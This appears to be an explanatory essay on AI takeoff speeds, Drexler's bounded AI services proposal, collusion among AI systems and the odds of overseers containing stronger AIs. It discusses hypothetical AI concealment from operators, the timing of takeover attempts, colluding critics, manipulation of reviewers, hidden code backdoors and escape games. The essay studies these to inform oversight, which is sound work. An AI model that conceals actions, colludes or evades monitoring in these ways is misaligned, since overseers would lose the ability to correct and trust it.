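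Nobody can yet tell whether this prediction is right. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen found in 2025 that judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of their five-minute conversations, but that is a far easier test than the one Yudkowsky described. Still, his remark fits poorly with a long period in which AIs are better than people at some things and worse at others, and the world has now spent several years in such a period. Christiano's 2021 forecast has held up well. He told Yudkowsky to expect poor coding assistants, then slightly better ones, and a large effect on the speed of programming well before any catastrophe.

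### The trends up to late 2026

Measurements of AI capability have improved a great deal since 2021. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes with 50% success, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR's estimates rise from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to 214 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025, about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. *Time Horizon 1.1*, which METR published in January 2026, put the doubling time at 89 days since 2024, compared with about 196 days since 2019. The UK AI Security Institute later estimated a doubling time of a little over four months, using a stricter standard of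 80% success.

METR's time-horizon curve became steeper, but no release on it made the sudden jump of the "brain in a box" scenario. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes, and its successor roughly doubled that within a few months. But METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the series can't show whether the strongest models of late 2026 have broken from the trend.

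Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 to 142.3 for o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at around 15 points a year, and it has kept to about that pace since. This looks like one acceleration followed by steady growth. But an average over many tests smooths out a jump in any one of them, so the index is only weak evidence against a threshold in a particular dangerous skill.

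The leading models have also had close competitors. On the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, models from Anthropic and OpenAI were tied for first place in early September 2026. By the end of the month, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, while Xiaomi reported 46.3 for the best open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download and run. Points do not convert directly into time, but Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. These comparisons leave out models that companies run privately, where a large lead is most likely to go unnoticed.

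AI's role in AI research is the most direct test of the 2021 debate. Christiano predicted that AI would automate this research gradually, before anything drastic happened. Yudkowsky said that AI doing all of it sounded like something that happens "after the end of the world", and so never happens. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made these ratings. In an independent test in 2026, Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished research papers. The agents managed all the engineering, but the papers' original authors judged two of the results and rejected both. Partial automation has arrived before full automation, as Christiano expected. If Anthropic's ratings are roughly right, AI's share of the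 work went from negligible to substantial in six months, which leaves overseers little time to learn from each stage.

If a measure of capability doubles every *d* months, a developer *k* months ahead leads by a factor of 2^(*k*/*d*). With a doubling time of four months, a three-month lead is a factor of about 1.7, a six-month lead 2.8, and a twelve-month lead 8. If the leader's model can handle tasks of 16 hours, the model of a rival six months behind can handle tasks of a little under 6 hours. With METR's shorter doubling time of 89 days, a six-month lead is a factor of about 4.

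Those factors describe task length, which is different from power. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained software work with a clear measure of success, and nobody is trying to stop the model from finishing them. A model that can do tasks three times as long may be no better at deceiving a suspicious person, but it may also be the first that can carry out an intrusion from start to finish. A system's power also depends on how many copies run, how fast they work, what they have access to, and what defenders are running. A weaker model with a thousand times the computing power might well hold off a stronger one, or it might miss the one weakness the stronger model needs.

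### Continuous progress can still be fast

None of these trends shows that takeoff will be slow. Takeoff can be continuous, meaning that progress has no large gaps, and still be over quickly. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* illustrates this with Mount Everest, where every point on the face is only slightly higher or lower than the points a millimeter away, but the face is still steep. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* says that people misread Christiano's term "slow" as a promise that powerful AI is far off, and prefers the terms "smooth" and "sharp".

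Smooth progress can become very steep under Christiano's own numbers. He imagined AI research speeding up with doubling times of 12 months, then 6, then 3. If the halving continued forever, all the doublings would fit within 24 months, since 12 + 6 + 3 + … = 24. A leader on this path would start out ahead of a rival three months behind on the same path by a factor of only 2^(3/12), about 1.2. When the leader completed its seventh doubling, shortly before the end of month 24, it would be at 128 times its starting level, and the rival would be at just under 8 times. The leader's advantage would have grown to a factor of about 17, even though progress was continuous and the lag stayed at three months.

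A real process would run into limits long before infinity, such as the supply of chips or the time that experiments take. But the example shows that a short lag protects overseers only while doubling times are much longer than the lag. Otherwise, the overseers' AI helpers could go from nearly equal to far behind within a few months, unless the leading developer itself supplies the helpers and sets aside computing power for them.

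Tom Davidson, a researcher who modeled the economics of takeoff, tried to estimate these limits in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*. Assuming that AGI arrives by 2100, he estimated how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks in the world economy to being able to do all of them. He put about 10% on less than three months (a figure he called especially shaky), 25% on less than a year, 50% on less than three years and 80% on less than ten. Takeoff looked longer when he counted from 20% to 100% of AI research instead, with about 10% on less than a year, 30% on less than three years and 70% on less than ten, because he expected AI to automate its own research before the wider economy. Anthropic's figure of 26% measures the work that one company's model leads, so it doesn't mark his starting point, but it does suggest that this point can't be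 very distant.

World output has not begun the four-year doubling in Christiano's definition. If AI far beyond the human level arrived within two or three years and output then exploded, takeoff would count as fast by his definition even if every AI capability had improved smoothly. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

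### The first system able to win

Yudkowsky replies that even if capabilities grow smoothly, some system will be the first that could defeat humanity if it tried, and nobody can have tested it, or any system like it, in that position. This argument is central to his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue, as in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, that all the experiments take place before an AI could escape and win, but the methods have to work after that, on the first try. They compare the problem to launching a space probe. Engineers can test a probe on the ground, but it is out of reach after launch, and probes have failed in space despite careful testing.

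Even in a slow takeoff, AI behavior can change abruptly. In his exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky used the example of an AI that wants to hide its actions from its operators. Before any AI can conceal its actions completely, one will be able to conceal 95% of their meaning. That weaker AI will do nothing suspicious, because it doesn't want to get caught, rather than strike 95% as hard. An even weaker one might clumsily avoid whatever its operators would punish, and Yudkowsky expected the operators to be pleased at how well it had learned what they considered bad.

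This is the best argument on Yudkowsky's side, and the trend data don't refute it. How much it proves depends partly on where the line between *before* and *after* falls. Whether an AI can win depends on its opponents. If they have well-defended networks, practice from earlier incidents and AIs that are nearly as capable, an AI must be much stronger to beat them than to beat an unprepared world. Slow takeoff can therefore move the line to a higher level of capability, but only if the defenders' AIs are really on their side, and it can't remove the line while AI keeps improving.

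Early warning also depends on whether a hostile AI would wait to act. If being caught is worth 0 to the AI and winning is worth 1, carrying on quietly is worth some value *w* in between, and the AI should make its attempt when it thinks its chance of winning exceeds *w*. An AI that expects to stay in place and grow stronger has a high *w*, so it waits, and its overseers learn nothing. But developers now replace their models within months. An AI that expects a successor with different goals has a low *w*, so it might try even when it is likely to fail, and fail in public. Smooth progress with frequent replacement therefore makes warnings more likely, though a patient AI, or one confident that its successor will share its goals, would give none.

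The argument also counts more against relying on an AI's goals than against restraining it. An AI's good behavior before it can defeat its overseers is little evidence of its motives, since a hostile AI might behave the same way. Overseers can test a barrier by asking people and AIs to attack it as hard as they can. They cannot test it against the first system able to defeat them, but if progress is continuous, that system will be only somewhat stronger than the strongest attacker they have already tried, and they can build in a margin. The margin they need depends on how well weaker overseers can contain a stronger AI.

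## Drexler's proposal of many bounded AI services instead of one agent

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about how suddenly a dangerous AI would arrive, but both were mostly thinking of an agent, a system that pursues goals in the world. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, doubted that highly capable AI had to take this form. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), he proposed comprehensive AI services, a model in which many bounded, task-focused systems together provide general AI capability. He meant it partly to describe how AI was already developing and partly to recommend that developers continue that way.

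If Drexler is right, overseers can apply restraints in many more places. Besides containing the system from outside, which is all they can do with a single agent, they can decide what information each service gets, how long it runs and what it may pass to the next.

### Services instead of a mind

A service here is a task that a system performs for a client, who may be a person or another program. Drexler's standard example is translation. A very good translator needs to know a lot about history, chemistry and human motives, but its job is to turn one text into another and stop. Services typically deliver bounded results using bounded resources in bounded time. One of the services is developing new services, so the collection could in time do anything an AGI could.

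Bostrom had argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Drexler applied this to goals that end when the job does. However intelligent it is, a system with such a goal has no use for extra resources or its own survival after the job. But a time limit doesn't remove reasons to cheat or resist shutdown during the job. An agent sent to fetch coffee, for example, still has a reason to avoid being switched off on the way.

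Drexler proposed discouraging cheating by having developers penalize a system for the computing power it uses and for any side effects. Optimizing the system harder would then remove whatever the task doesn't need. He wrote that components optimized in this way "will have no spare time to daydream about world domination". He compared this with how a race car can't carry a busload of passengers and a bus will never set a speed record.

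He also thought that the usual idea of superintelligence confused learning with competence. People call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for performing well. An expert who could no longer form long-term memories might still solve hard problems. AI developers routinely separate the two. They train a system and release it as fixed software, then collect experience from all the copies in use and train the next version centrally. Users therefore get the same system that the developers tested, and it does not change itself while it works.

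The early texts expected very rapid progress to come from an AI that rewrites itself. Drexler thought equally rapid progress could come from automating AI research, which consists of separate tasks such as designing training algorithms, searching for better network designs, building benchmarks and designing chips. If AI can eventually do any human task, it can do these too, and each improvement speeds up the rest. This process may produce agents but doesn't need them, and no system in it has to modify itself or act in the outside world.

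This process could be fast, so Drexler considered whether human oversight would slow it down. He argued that people may cause delays if they take part in each step of the research, but need not if they only set its objectives or monitor what it produces. He expected people to be more closely involved where developers turn the results into products that affect the world, because that work includes finding out what people want.

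Overseers don't need to understand how each component works internally either. Drexler accepted that neural networks are opaque and may stay so, and placed the restraints at their boundaries. Developers choose what information a component receives during training and use, how much computing time it gets, whether it remembers anything between tasks, and which other components it can reach. These limits carry over from one component to the next, because a component can't pass on information it doesn't have, even in an unreadable code. Overseers can also watch which services a system calls on. A program that organizes food production can reasonably consult services on cooking and delivery, but a request about making nerve poisons should set off an alarm.

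Yudkowsky's argument from search concerns barriers that work only if designers think of every escape route. Withholding a fact is a different kind of barrier, because designers only have to make sure that the fact is absent and that the system can't infer it. But Drexler also wanted services with very broad knowledge, such as translators and models that predict what people would approve of. For these he relied on training for a narrow task, and checking that a knowledgeable system has no goals beyond that task is much harder than checking that a fact is missing from its inputs.

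### How services could design a footbridge

Drexler described how a set of AI services could do engineering design, with people discussing what they want and the systems generating and testing candidate designs. A city that needs a footbridge, for example, could use these services to design it.

1. A conversational system asks the city's engineer what the bridge is for. Another system turns the answers into a specification, with a span of 40 meters, a maximum load and a budget.
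2. Five proposers, trained in different ways, each receive the specification and one hour of computing time. None of them sees the others' work.
3. Ordinary simulation software tests the designs and scores them.
4. Several critics look for faults. One concentrates on weak joints, another on floods and a third on understated costs. Developers have trained them with rewards for faults that a separate test confirms.
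5. A model that predicts human approval flags anything people would probably object to, such as steps that keep out wheelchairs.
6. The engineer receives the three best remaining designs, with their costs, benefits and risks, and chooses one or none. The systems then stop and keep no memory of the job.

None of these systems has the job of getting a bridge built. The proposers could still have a reason to manipulate the engineer, depending on how their developers score them. Suppose one design would be worth 10 points if the city built it, and the engineer has a 50% chance of accepting it. Another would be worth 8 points and has a 90% chance. A proposer scored on what gets built expects 0.5 × 10 = 5 points from the first and 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 from the second, so it recommends the worse design. It can also raise its expected score with any trick that makes the engineer more likely to accept. A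 proposer scored on how good a design would be *if* the engineer accepted it compares 10 with 8, so it recommends the better design and gains nothing from persuasion.

Drexler recommended the second kind of scoring, but he admitted that competition might favor the first, since customers often choose advice because it appeals to them, much as readers choose news.

### When AI systems would collude

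The footbridge procedure fails if the systems work together against the engineer. A proposer might hide a flaw that serves its own purposes, and the critics might not report it. Many safety researchers had dismissed checks and balances among AIs for this reason. Drexler assumed that any single system might be untrustworthy and listed five conditions that make deceptive cooperation easier and five that make it harder.

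| | Favors collusion | Disrupts collusion |
|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | Few | Many |
| Effect of defectors | Partial collusion is enough | Collusion fails unless it is complete |
| Similarity | Shared histories and objectives | Different histories, opposed objectives |
| Decisions | Repeated, with actions that everyone can see | Single moves, with most actions hidden |
| Knowledge | Everyone knows that these conditions hold, and knows that the others know | Many important facts about the situation are not common knowledge |

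He argued that ordinary good design supplies the conditions in the last column. Developers who want better answers will use several different systems that compete to propose them. They will also add a variety of critics to catch bad answers, and any one critic can expose a deception. Proposers and critics will have opposed objectives. If developers use a fixed copy without memory for each problem, every decision is a single move, and no system can reward or punish another for what it did last time. If each system receives only what its task requires, it will usually have little information about the wider situation.

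Under these conditions, adding more untrustworthy systems can make the whole safer. Suppose a deception works only if every critic joins in, and each critic has a 90% chance of joining, independently of the others. With 20 critics, the deception succeeds with probability 0.9²⁰, about 12%. With 50, it is about 0.5%. But if the critics are copies that always decide alike, the probability stays at 90% no matter how many there are. (Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one shared cause defeats several layers at once.)

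Using many critics also produces more false alarms. If 20 honest critics each wrongly reject 5% of sound designs, and their errors are independent, at least one will object to about 64% of sound designs (1 − 0.95²⁰). Somebody then has to decide which objections are right.

Defenders of the goals-not-restraints doctrine reply that the systems would recognize the arrangement and get around it. If twenty minds far smarter than people can all do better by cooperating, they will probably find a way, for example by predicting one another's choices and cooperating with whichever minds would do the same. The people who tried to make cooperation look unattractive may have overlooked something. Drexler answered that minds clever enough to infer that others like themselves exist would also infer that different systems exist, including adversarial judges, and would realize that deception was risky. He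 quoted Christiano, who thought that the argument for robust collusion made many implicit assumptions that he had yet to see anyone spell out.

Neither side has a proof, and much depends on what the AI critics want. A critic that cares only about finding a fault in a particular bridge gains nothing by conspiring, while one that cares about the distant future might gain a great deal. Drexler's scheme therefore still needs developers to have some success in shaping motivation, but less than the doctrine does, because one honest critic may be enough to expose a deception, provided people believe it.

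Drexler's scheme also has a drawback that a single confined AI engineer wouldn't. AI critics that look for deception have to reason about deception and other minds, which are dangerous skills. Some defenders of the doctrine would rather build one AI that thinks only about physical engineering, and shut it down if it ever starts thinking about people or other AIs. The AIs that make proposals in Drexler's scheme could have equally narrow knowledge, but the AIs that critique them sometimes could not.

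### What the argument takes for granted

Drexler explicitly assumed that developers can control the information their systems receive during both development and use. He thought this followed from the nature of digital systems, and in principle it does, since somebody chooses every file a computer reads. But nobody reads all the text used to train a large language model, which includes discussions of AI safety and of how AIs might collude. Once these models can browse the web, they also take in pages that no developer chose, so it is hard to keep them ignorant of their general circumstances.

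He also assumed that developers could build systems that answer questions at a superhuman level, and his argument was about systems that only answer, leaving a person to decide whether to act. If the systems act directly, a successful deception may do its damage before any critic has looked at it. Even with systems that only answer, somebody has to tell a sound objection from an unsound one. A simulation can often show whether an objection to a footbridge design is sound, but no comparable test exists for a plan to reform a country's banks.

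Drexler did not expect developers to make these assumptions true by locking useful AI away, so his restraints had to suit products people wanted to use. One section of *Reframing Superintelligence* is titled "Competitive AI capabilities will not be boxed".

He also said that AI services "mitigate but do not solve" the problem of controlling agents. Services able to build almost any AI system could also build a dangerous agent, and would make this easier than before. He thought AGI would probably arrive unless somebody actively prevented it, because so many people wanted it. He saw no sharp line between a safe set of services and an unsafe agent. He hoped that people would first use AI services to build strong defenses, so that a later agent would find it hard to take over the world.

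The services would bring other risks even without such an agent. Criminals and hostile governments could use them. Useful products could destroy jobs or upset a military balance, and others could please people while harming them, as addictive games already do. Services that depend on one another might start to behave like an agent without anyone planning it. Drexler was especially worried that people might deliberately build adaptive agents with open-ended goals, such as making as much money as possible.

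### Why tools might become agents

Drexler thought people had little reason to build general agents, because services could do everything useful that an agent could. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, had already argued the opposite in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). A tool AI only supplies information, like a map program that suggests a route but leaves the driving to a person. Branwen argued that agents would beat tools commercially because they don't have to wait for people. He also thought agents would be more intelligent, because a system that can choose what to pay attention to, what data to learn from and what experiments to run will learn more than one that can't.

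The commercial argument is that skipping human approvals can give a company a large advantage over a rival that requires them. Suppose a task takes 200 steps of five seconds each. An agent working alone finishes in about 17 minutes. If a person spends one minute approving each step, the task takes about 217 minutes, 13 times as long.

Drexler partly answers this. He accepts that competition may force people to hand over fast tactical decisions, such as guiding a missile or trading shares. But he argues that an AI able to make an excellent strategic decision can also suggest several excellent options, and a person can choose among them quickly. In the example, one minute spent choosing at the end adds very little time. Waiting until the end to choose is safe if the 200 steps take place inside a simulation, as they mostly do for the footbridge. But if the steps send messages, spend money or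 change other people's computers, those actions have already happened by the time the person chooses.

His answer to the argument about intelligence is more convincing. Choosing data and searching for better network designs are research tasks, and developers can give them to separate systems that act only inside a computer and don't have to be part of the finished product. But some people would still want an agent for its own sake. Someone who wants more money may prefer a system that earns it over any number of services that help produce useful things.

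Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, made a more sympathetic criticism in *Comments on CAIS* (2019). He agreed that AI services would outperform people in many ways before any single system did. But he thought Drexler underestimated how far the services would converge on something like a single agent with goals. Even if Drexler's model was right about the first stage of AI development, it might be less accurate about the period when AI becomes truly dangerous.

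The footbridge example shows how such a convergence might happen. A city with hundreds of building projects would like a system that remembers which contractors were late, moves money between projects and orders new designs when plans change. It could give a coordinating service a permanent memory, a long-term objective and permission to call on all the other services. The city would then have an agent, even though the other services hadn't changed. Drexler's model explicitly includes services that coordinate others, so it permits this step, and his restraints would depend on the city choosing to do without the convenience.

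Robin Hanson took up the same question in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, a blog post from February 2019. AI services are lumpy if a few big systems supply most of the capability, and less lumpy if many suppliers each provide small pieces of it. Hanson had long argued that progress comes mostly from many small innovations, and he doubted that AI would be an exception. The answer matters for Drexler's conditions because a market with many suppliers would produce different proposers and critics by itself, while in a lumpy market someone would have to create that variety deliberately.

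### What language models changed

OpenAI published its first paper on the language model GPT-2 a month after Drexler's report came out. Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, Drexler reviewed most of the report's sections and judged that his abstract model still fitted reality "quite well", although the technology was very different from anything he had expected.

Drexler had imagined specialized systems for specialized services, but a single language model could translate, summarize, write code and answer medical questions. He saw this as less of a problem than it might seem, because developers still adapt general models to particular tasks through further training and instructions, and a general model makes this easier. Still, this generality weakens two of his earlier arguments. He had written that a translation system would reliably lack unrelated skills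 such as guiding a vehicle, but useful products built on general models can keep a huge range of skills their current task doesn't need. He had also argued that a single general agent would be harder to build than a set of services, and he now conceded that language models weakened this argument significantly, though not decisively.

Drexler also conceded that agents seemed easier to build than he had thought, and that people would probably build them even though services had made them less valuable. In his view, language models had no goals of their own, but they could play a character who did and so become systems that pursued those goals. He called this "far from reassuring", since such a model might act out the worst kind of agent whether or not it was rational to do so.

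Other predictions had held up better. Language models had learned to predict human approval, as Drexler had hoped, so an AI that at least tries to serve people can tell when they would object to a plan. He noted that most AI nightmare scenarios involve serious crimes, and suggested that systems consult the law. He thought the new technology also helped prevent collusion, because developers could make models differ through training and instructions, and didn't have to give them memory or let them communicate. He expected the main threat to come from people who misuse AI. But the retrospective skipped twelve sections, including those on design services and on competitive pressure to hand over strategic decisions, which Branwen's argument bears on most directly.

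Another reappraisal, *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, kept much of the original model but faulted it for neglecting foundation models, large models that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Its author had understood Drexler to mean that developers would train a new model from scratch for every task in the economy. A commenter on the piece went further and saw a trend toward "one huge system that acts as a unified entity". The commenter conflates generality with unity. A model is general if it can do many things, and a group of systems is unified if they act for a common purpose. GPT-4 was far more general than earlier models, but two copies of it working for different customers were not necessarily pursuing the same end.

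In his later writing, Drexler still divided work among many bounded systems, but suggested that these could be language models. He proposed "open agencies", in which people guide AI systems with separate roles, as an alternative to a single opaque agent. In his January 2025 essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, published in his newsletter *AI Prospects*, he still maintained that people can use AIs smarter than themselves without having to trust them.

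### The forecast in 2026

Much of today's AI resembles what Drexler described. Developers release models in fixed versions and train the next version separately. Products usually combine several programs, with one searching documents, another writing an answer and a third checking it for forbidden content. Specialized systems predict the shapes of proteins or transcribe speech. AI also does a growing share of AI research, but it helps build successors rather than rewriting itself while it runs.

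Drexler was wrong about what customers would want. The leading companies now sell general models as agents that work for long periods, use other software and take many steps without approval. This is closer to Branwen's forecast, at least commercially. The agents' tasks still end, but some would take a skilled person many hours, which gives an agent many opportunities to acquire access or resources.

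Companies also often run many copies of one model at once, which meets several of the conditions in the first column of Drexler's table. The copies share a history and, usually, an objective. They often work in the same files, where each can see what the others have done, and they may keep notes that outlast a single session. Even without communicating, they can have some common knowledge, because a copy can estimate what another will do by considering what it would do itself. Making one copy the proposer and another the critic changes their instructions, but they still have the same training and many of the same blind spots.

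Having many AI agents gives little protection when they act in the world. The AI critics in Drexler's proposal are useful because a single honest one can foil a deception. But a few agents may be able to do harm while the rest do nothing, so they don't all need to collude.

Developers can still choose the conditions in the other column by using another company's model as the critic, starting each job with a fresh copy, closing the channels between agents and leaving the final decision to a person. These measures add expense or delay, and rivals who skip them will be faster. Critic models from different companies are also trained on much of the same public writing, so even they provide fewer independent checks than there are critics.

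## The capability gap between an AI and its overseers

All the checks described so far work less well as the capability gap grows, meaning the extent to which an AI's relevant abilities exceed those of its overseers. Both sides of the dispute agree about the extremes. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky gave a sponge as an example of something that is safe because it can do so little. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano accepted that people would have very little chance of keeping control of their future if incredibly powerful unaligned AIs were running on a server farm.

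Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about AIs of intermediate capability. Yudkowsky thinks restraints stop working before an AI becomes useful enough to matter, while Christiano thinks an AI can do a lot of good before it becomes that dangerous.

### What the gap is made of

The gap isn't a single number, because an AI can be ahead of its overseers in some ways and behind in others.

The most obvious part of the gap is skill at the task. A reviewer who is a worse programmer than the AI may miss a flaw in its code. But the reviewer only has to recognize the flaw, and Christiano argued that checking work is much easier than producing it in almost every field of research and development.

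The capability gap also depends on what each side knows about the safeguards, because an AI that knows how it is monitored needs less skill to avoid detection. Overseers start with an advantage, since they know which records they read and which alarms they have set. But language models learn from public writing that describes many common safeguards, and an agent that works on its developer's own software may come across the rest.

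Speed and numbers matter even if no single AI is smarter than a person. On Daniel Filan's podcast, Christiano (2021) described a hypothetical world of 10 billion people and 100 billion human-level AIs, in which the AIs do nearly all the important work. If people then wanted to turn the AIs off, they would have nobody else to give the work to, and the AIs could stop them. AIs can also outpace their overseers inside one company. Suppose 500 agents each finish one piece of work an hour, which together makes 12,000 a day, and 20 reviewers can each check 15 a day. The reviewers can check 300 pieces, or 2.5% of the work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports finding no literature on how to scale human oversight to such volumes.

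An AI may also persuade a reviewer to approve something the reviewer would otherwise reject. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), experiments have found that judges make more mistakes when they hear one model, which argues for the wrong answer half the time, than when they hear two models argue for opposite answers. When the judges were people, many of their mistakes happened because the model obscured the relevant evidence. Overseers can bring in another AI. In the experiments of *LLM Wardens* (2026), an off-the-shelf model that watched the conversation significantly reduced a manipulative model's success. Overseers can also ignore the AI's arguments and accept a claim only if it passes certain checks. If each check lets a false claim through at most half the time, and the checks are independent, then ten checks let it through less than once in 1,000. But many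 claims that matter for safety have no such checks.

The overseers also have advantages that a comparison of skills leaves out. They choose what the AI can see, what tools it has and how long it runs. They can examine its internal workings, and they can put it in the same situation as often as they like, which no one can do with a human suspect. If an AI does something harmful in 2% of runs, overseers have about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of seeing it at least once in 100 runs. If the rate is 0.1%, the chance falls to about 10%.

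These advantages help only if overseers use them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) distinguishes the oversight an organization could achieve from the oversight it does achieve, because the organization may skip checks to save money or through negligence. It also treats the amount of oversight needed as a separate quantity. An organization can therefore get better at oversight and still fall further short of what it needs, if its AIs take on riskier work.

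### The odds at a given gap

Chess players measure differences in skill with the Elo system, which turns the difference between two ratings into a chance of winning. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, applied it to contests between an AI and an overseer. If the overseer has rating *G* and the AI has rating *H*, the overseer wins with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

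Ratings are on a logarithmic scale. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022), 400 points correspond to a tenfold difference in playing strength. An overseer with the same rating as the AI wins 50% of the time. If the AI is 200 points ahead, it is about 3.16 times as strong (10^0.5), and the overseer wins 24% of the time. If the AI is 400 points ahead, the overseer wins one time in eleven, or 9%.

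Under the formula, the overseer's chance of winning falls gradually as the AI's rating rises, with no threshold at which restraint suddenly fails. Matching the AI's rating is far from enough, because the overseer would still lose half the time. To win 99% of the time, the overseer needs a lead of about 800 points. Overseers who are less capable than the AI can get such a lead only by arranging the contest so that their side is much easier to play.

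### Four games between an AI and its overseer

To test how much the setting matters, Engels and colleagues had language models play four games in which one side tried to defeat oversight and the other tried to maintain it. They matched the models against one another in both roles and used the results to rate each model separately as an attacker and as an overseer. They compared these ratings with the models' general ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers.

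"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" predicts that a model's skill at a game stays flat until the model is capable enough to play, then rises in a straight line with general ability, and levels off once the model plays perfectly. The paper reports this pattern in a simple counting game, in which two players take turns adding to a total until it reaches 21 and models compete by writing programs that play. For four oversight games, it fits lines to the ratings and uses them to estimate how often overseers would succeed against an AI 400 points above them in general ability.

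| Game | What happens | As general ability rises | Overseers' estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers try to identify a hidden killer who removes one player each night | Both sides improve, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Two models argue for opposite answers, and the overseer judges which is right | Judges improve, debaters don't | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | The attacker hides a fault in a program that still passes its tests, and the overseer inspects the code | Attackers improve quickly, overseers hardly at all | 10.0% |
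| Wargames | An AI tries to escape from a fictional company over five simulated months while a monitor tries to stop it | Overseers improve, attackers hardly at all | 9.4% |

In Debate, a judge who guesses at random is right 50% of the time, so the figure for Debate is less impressive than it looks beside the other three. All four estimates assume that the overseers use the best available chain of intermediate models, so a single overseer could do no better.

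These numbers are less certain than their decimal places suggest. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest attackers won no more than about half their games against the weakest overseers, so the estimate of 10% seems to depend on extending the fitted lines to stronger models than anyone had tested. More capable attackers also produced working backdoors more often but weren't better at hiding them. Their advantage might therefore level off once nearly all their backdoors work, whereas the estimates depend on it continuing to grow.

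The games simplify both the attack and the oversight. The attackers were instructed to play a part, and a model that can describe an escape may not be able to carry one out. The backdoors were simpler than real ones and often obvious to people. The two debaters always opposed each other, though real AIs might cooperate to deceive the judge. The overseers could not rerun the attacker or look inside it, and an attacker that was caught lost only the game. In real use, one detected attempt could lead the developer to withdraw every copy of the model.

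Later studies have addressed other parts of the problem. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), for example, cites these results but develops a method for supervising agents while they act. *Comprehension Audits* found no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight schemes in production, so nobody can yet check the estimates against experience.

### When a chain of overseers helps

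Christiano hoped each AI could help people check a slightly stronger one. Engels and colleagues worked out when such a chain makes oversight more likely to succeed. Splitting a large capability gap into several smaller steps makes oversight easier at each step, but it has to succeed at every one.

The table applies their model to two cases, assuming that the final AI is 800 points above the first overseer in general ability and that skill at the game rises point for point with general ability. In the first case, an overseer and an attacker of equal general ability are evenly matched. In the second, the setting gives the overseer a 400-point advantage.

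| Steps | Gap at each step | Overall success, evenly matched | Overall success, 400-point advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 1.0% | 9% |
| 2 | 400 | 0.8% | 25% |
| 4 | 200 | 0.3% | 33% |
| 8 | 100 | 0.03% | 27% |

If the two sides are evenly matched, a chain only adds chances to lose. If the overseers have an advantage, lengthening the chain helps until the harm from extra contests outweighs the benefit of smaller gaps. Engels and colleagues proved that the best step size approaches 400/ln 10, about 174 points, as the overseers' advantage becomes very large. In three of their games, longer chains became better as the total gap grew. In Backdoor Code, two steps were best for a middle range of gaps, but a single step was best for larger gaps because the attackers had become so much better than the overseers.

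The model assumes that when an overseer wins, the next overseer is a fully trustworthy AI, and that the contests are independent. Real chains might do worse, since a fault one overseer misses could make the next less reliable. The calculation still supports part of Christiano's case. Small steps between models are valuable, but only if checking is easier than deceiving. Developers can't get that advantage just by releasing models more often.

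### Whether a containable AI can be useful

Yudkowsky's main objection in *AGI Ruin* is that an AI weak enough to restrain can't stop a careless company from building a stronger one six months later. He calls this the "safe-but-useless" tradeoff, and concludes that somebody has to use AI for a "pivotal act", a very large action that prevents everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world.

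His example was burning all the world's GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI. He chose it as a mild overestimate of the power needed, not as a recommendation. People can't do anything like this today, so an AI that could would have to find methods its makers had not come close to finding. He argued that no such AI would be safe merely because it was weak. He also didn't think developers could limit its abilities to the job, because any method of driving red cars, for example, also works for blue ones.

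The argument concludes too quickly that if people can't do something, only an uncontrollable AI could. Sometimes people fail because they need an idea that is beyond them, but sometimes they just lack enough skilled labor. A thousand copies of a competent researcher could finish work that twenty people never would, even if those people could understand every result. Yudkowsky could fairly answer that rivals would have their own copies, and that extra labor alone would not stop those rivals.

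Christiano rejected the idea that any one act has to be pivotal. He thought aligned AIs could reduce the danger by doing alignment research, by demonstrating convincingly that unaligned AI is dangerous, and by using up opportunities that an unaligned AI might otherwise exploit to grow explosively. They would be able to suggest ideas, find problems in them and propose changes well before they could double the pace of AI research. By the time they could double it, he expected them to speed up alignment research greatly as well. He conceded that this doesn't make the problem go away, since AIs might also fail to solve alignment. (A separate field of research studies how people can get useful work from AIs they don't trust while safeguards are in place.)

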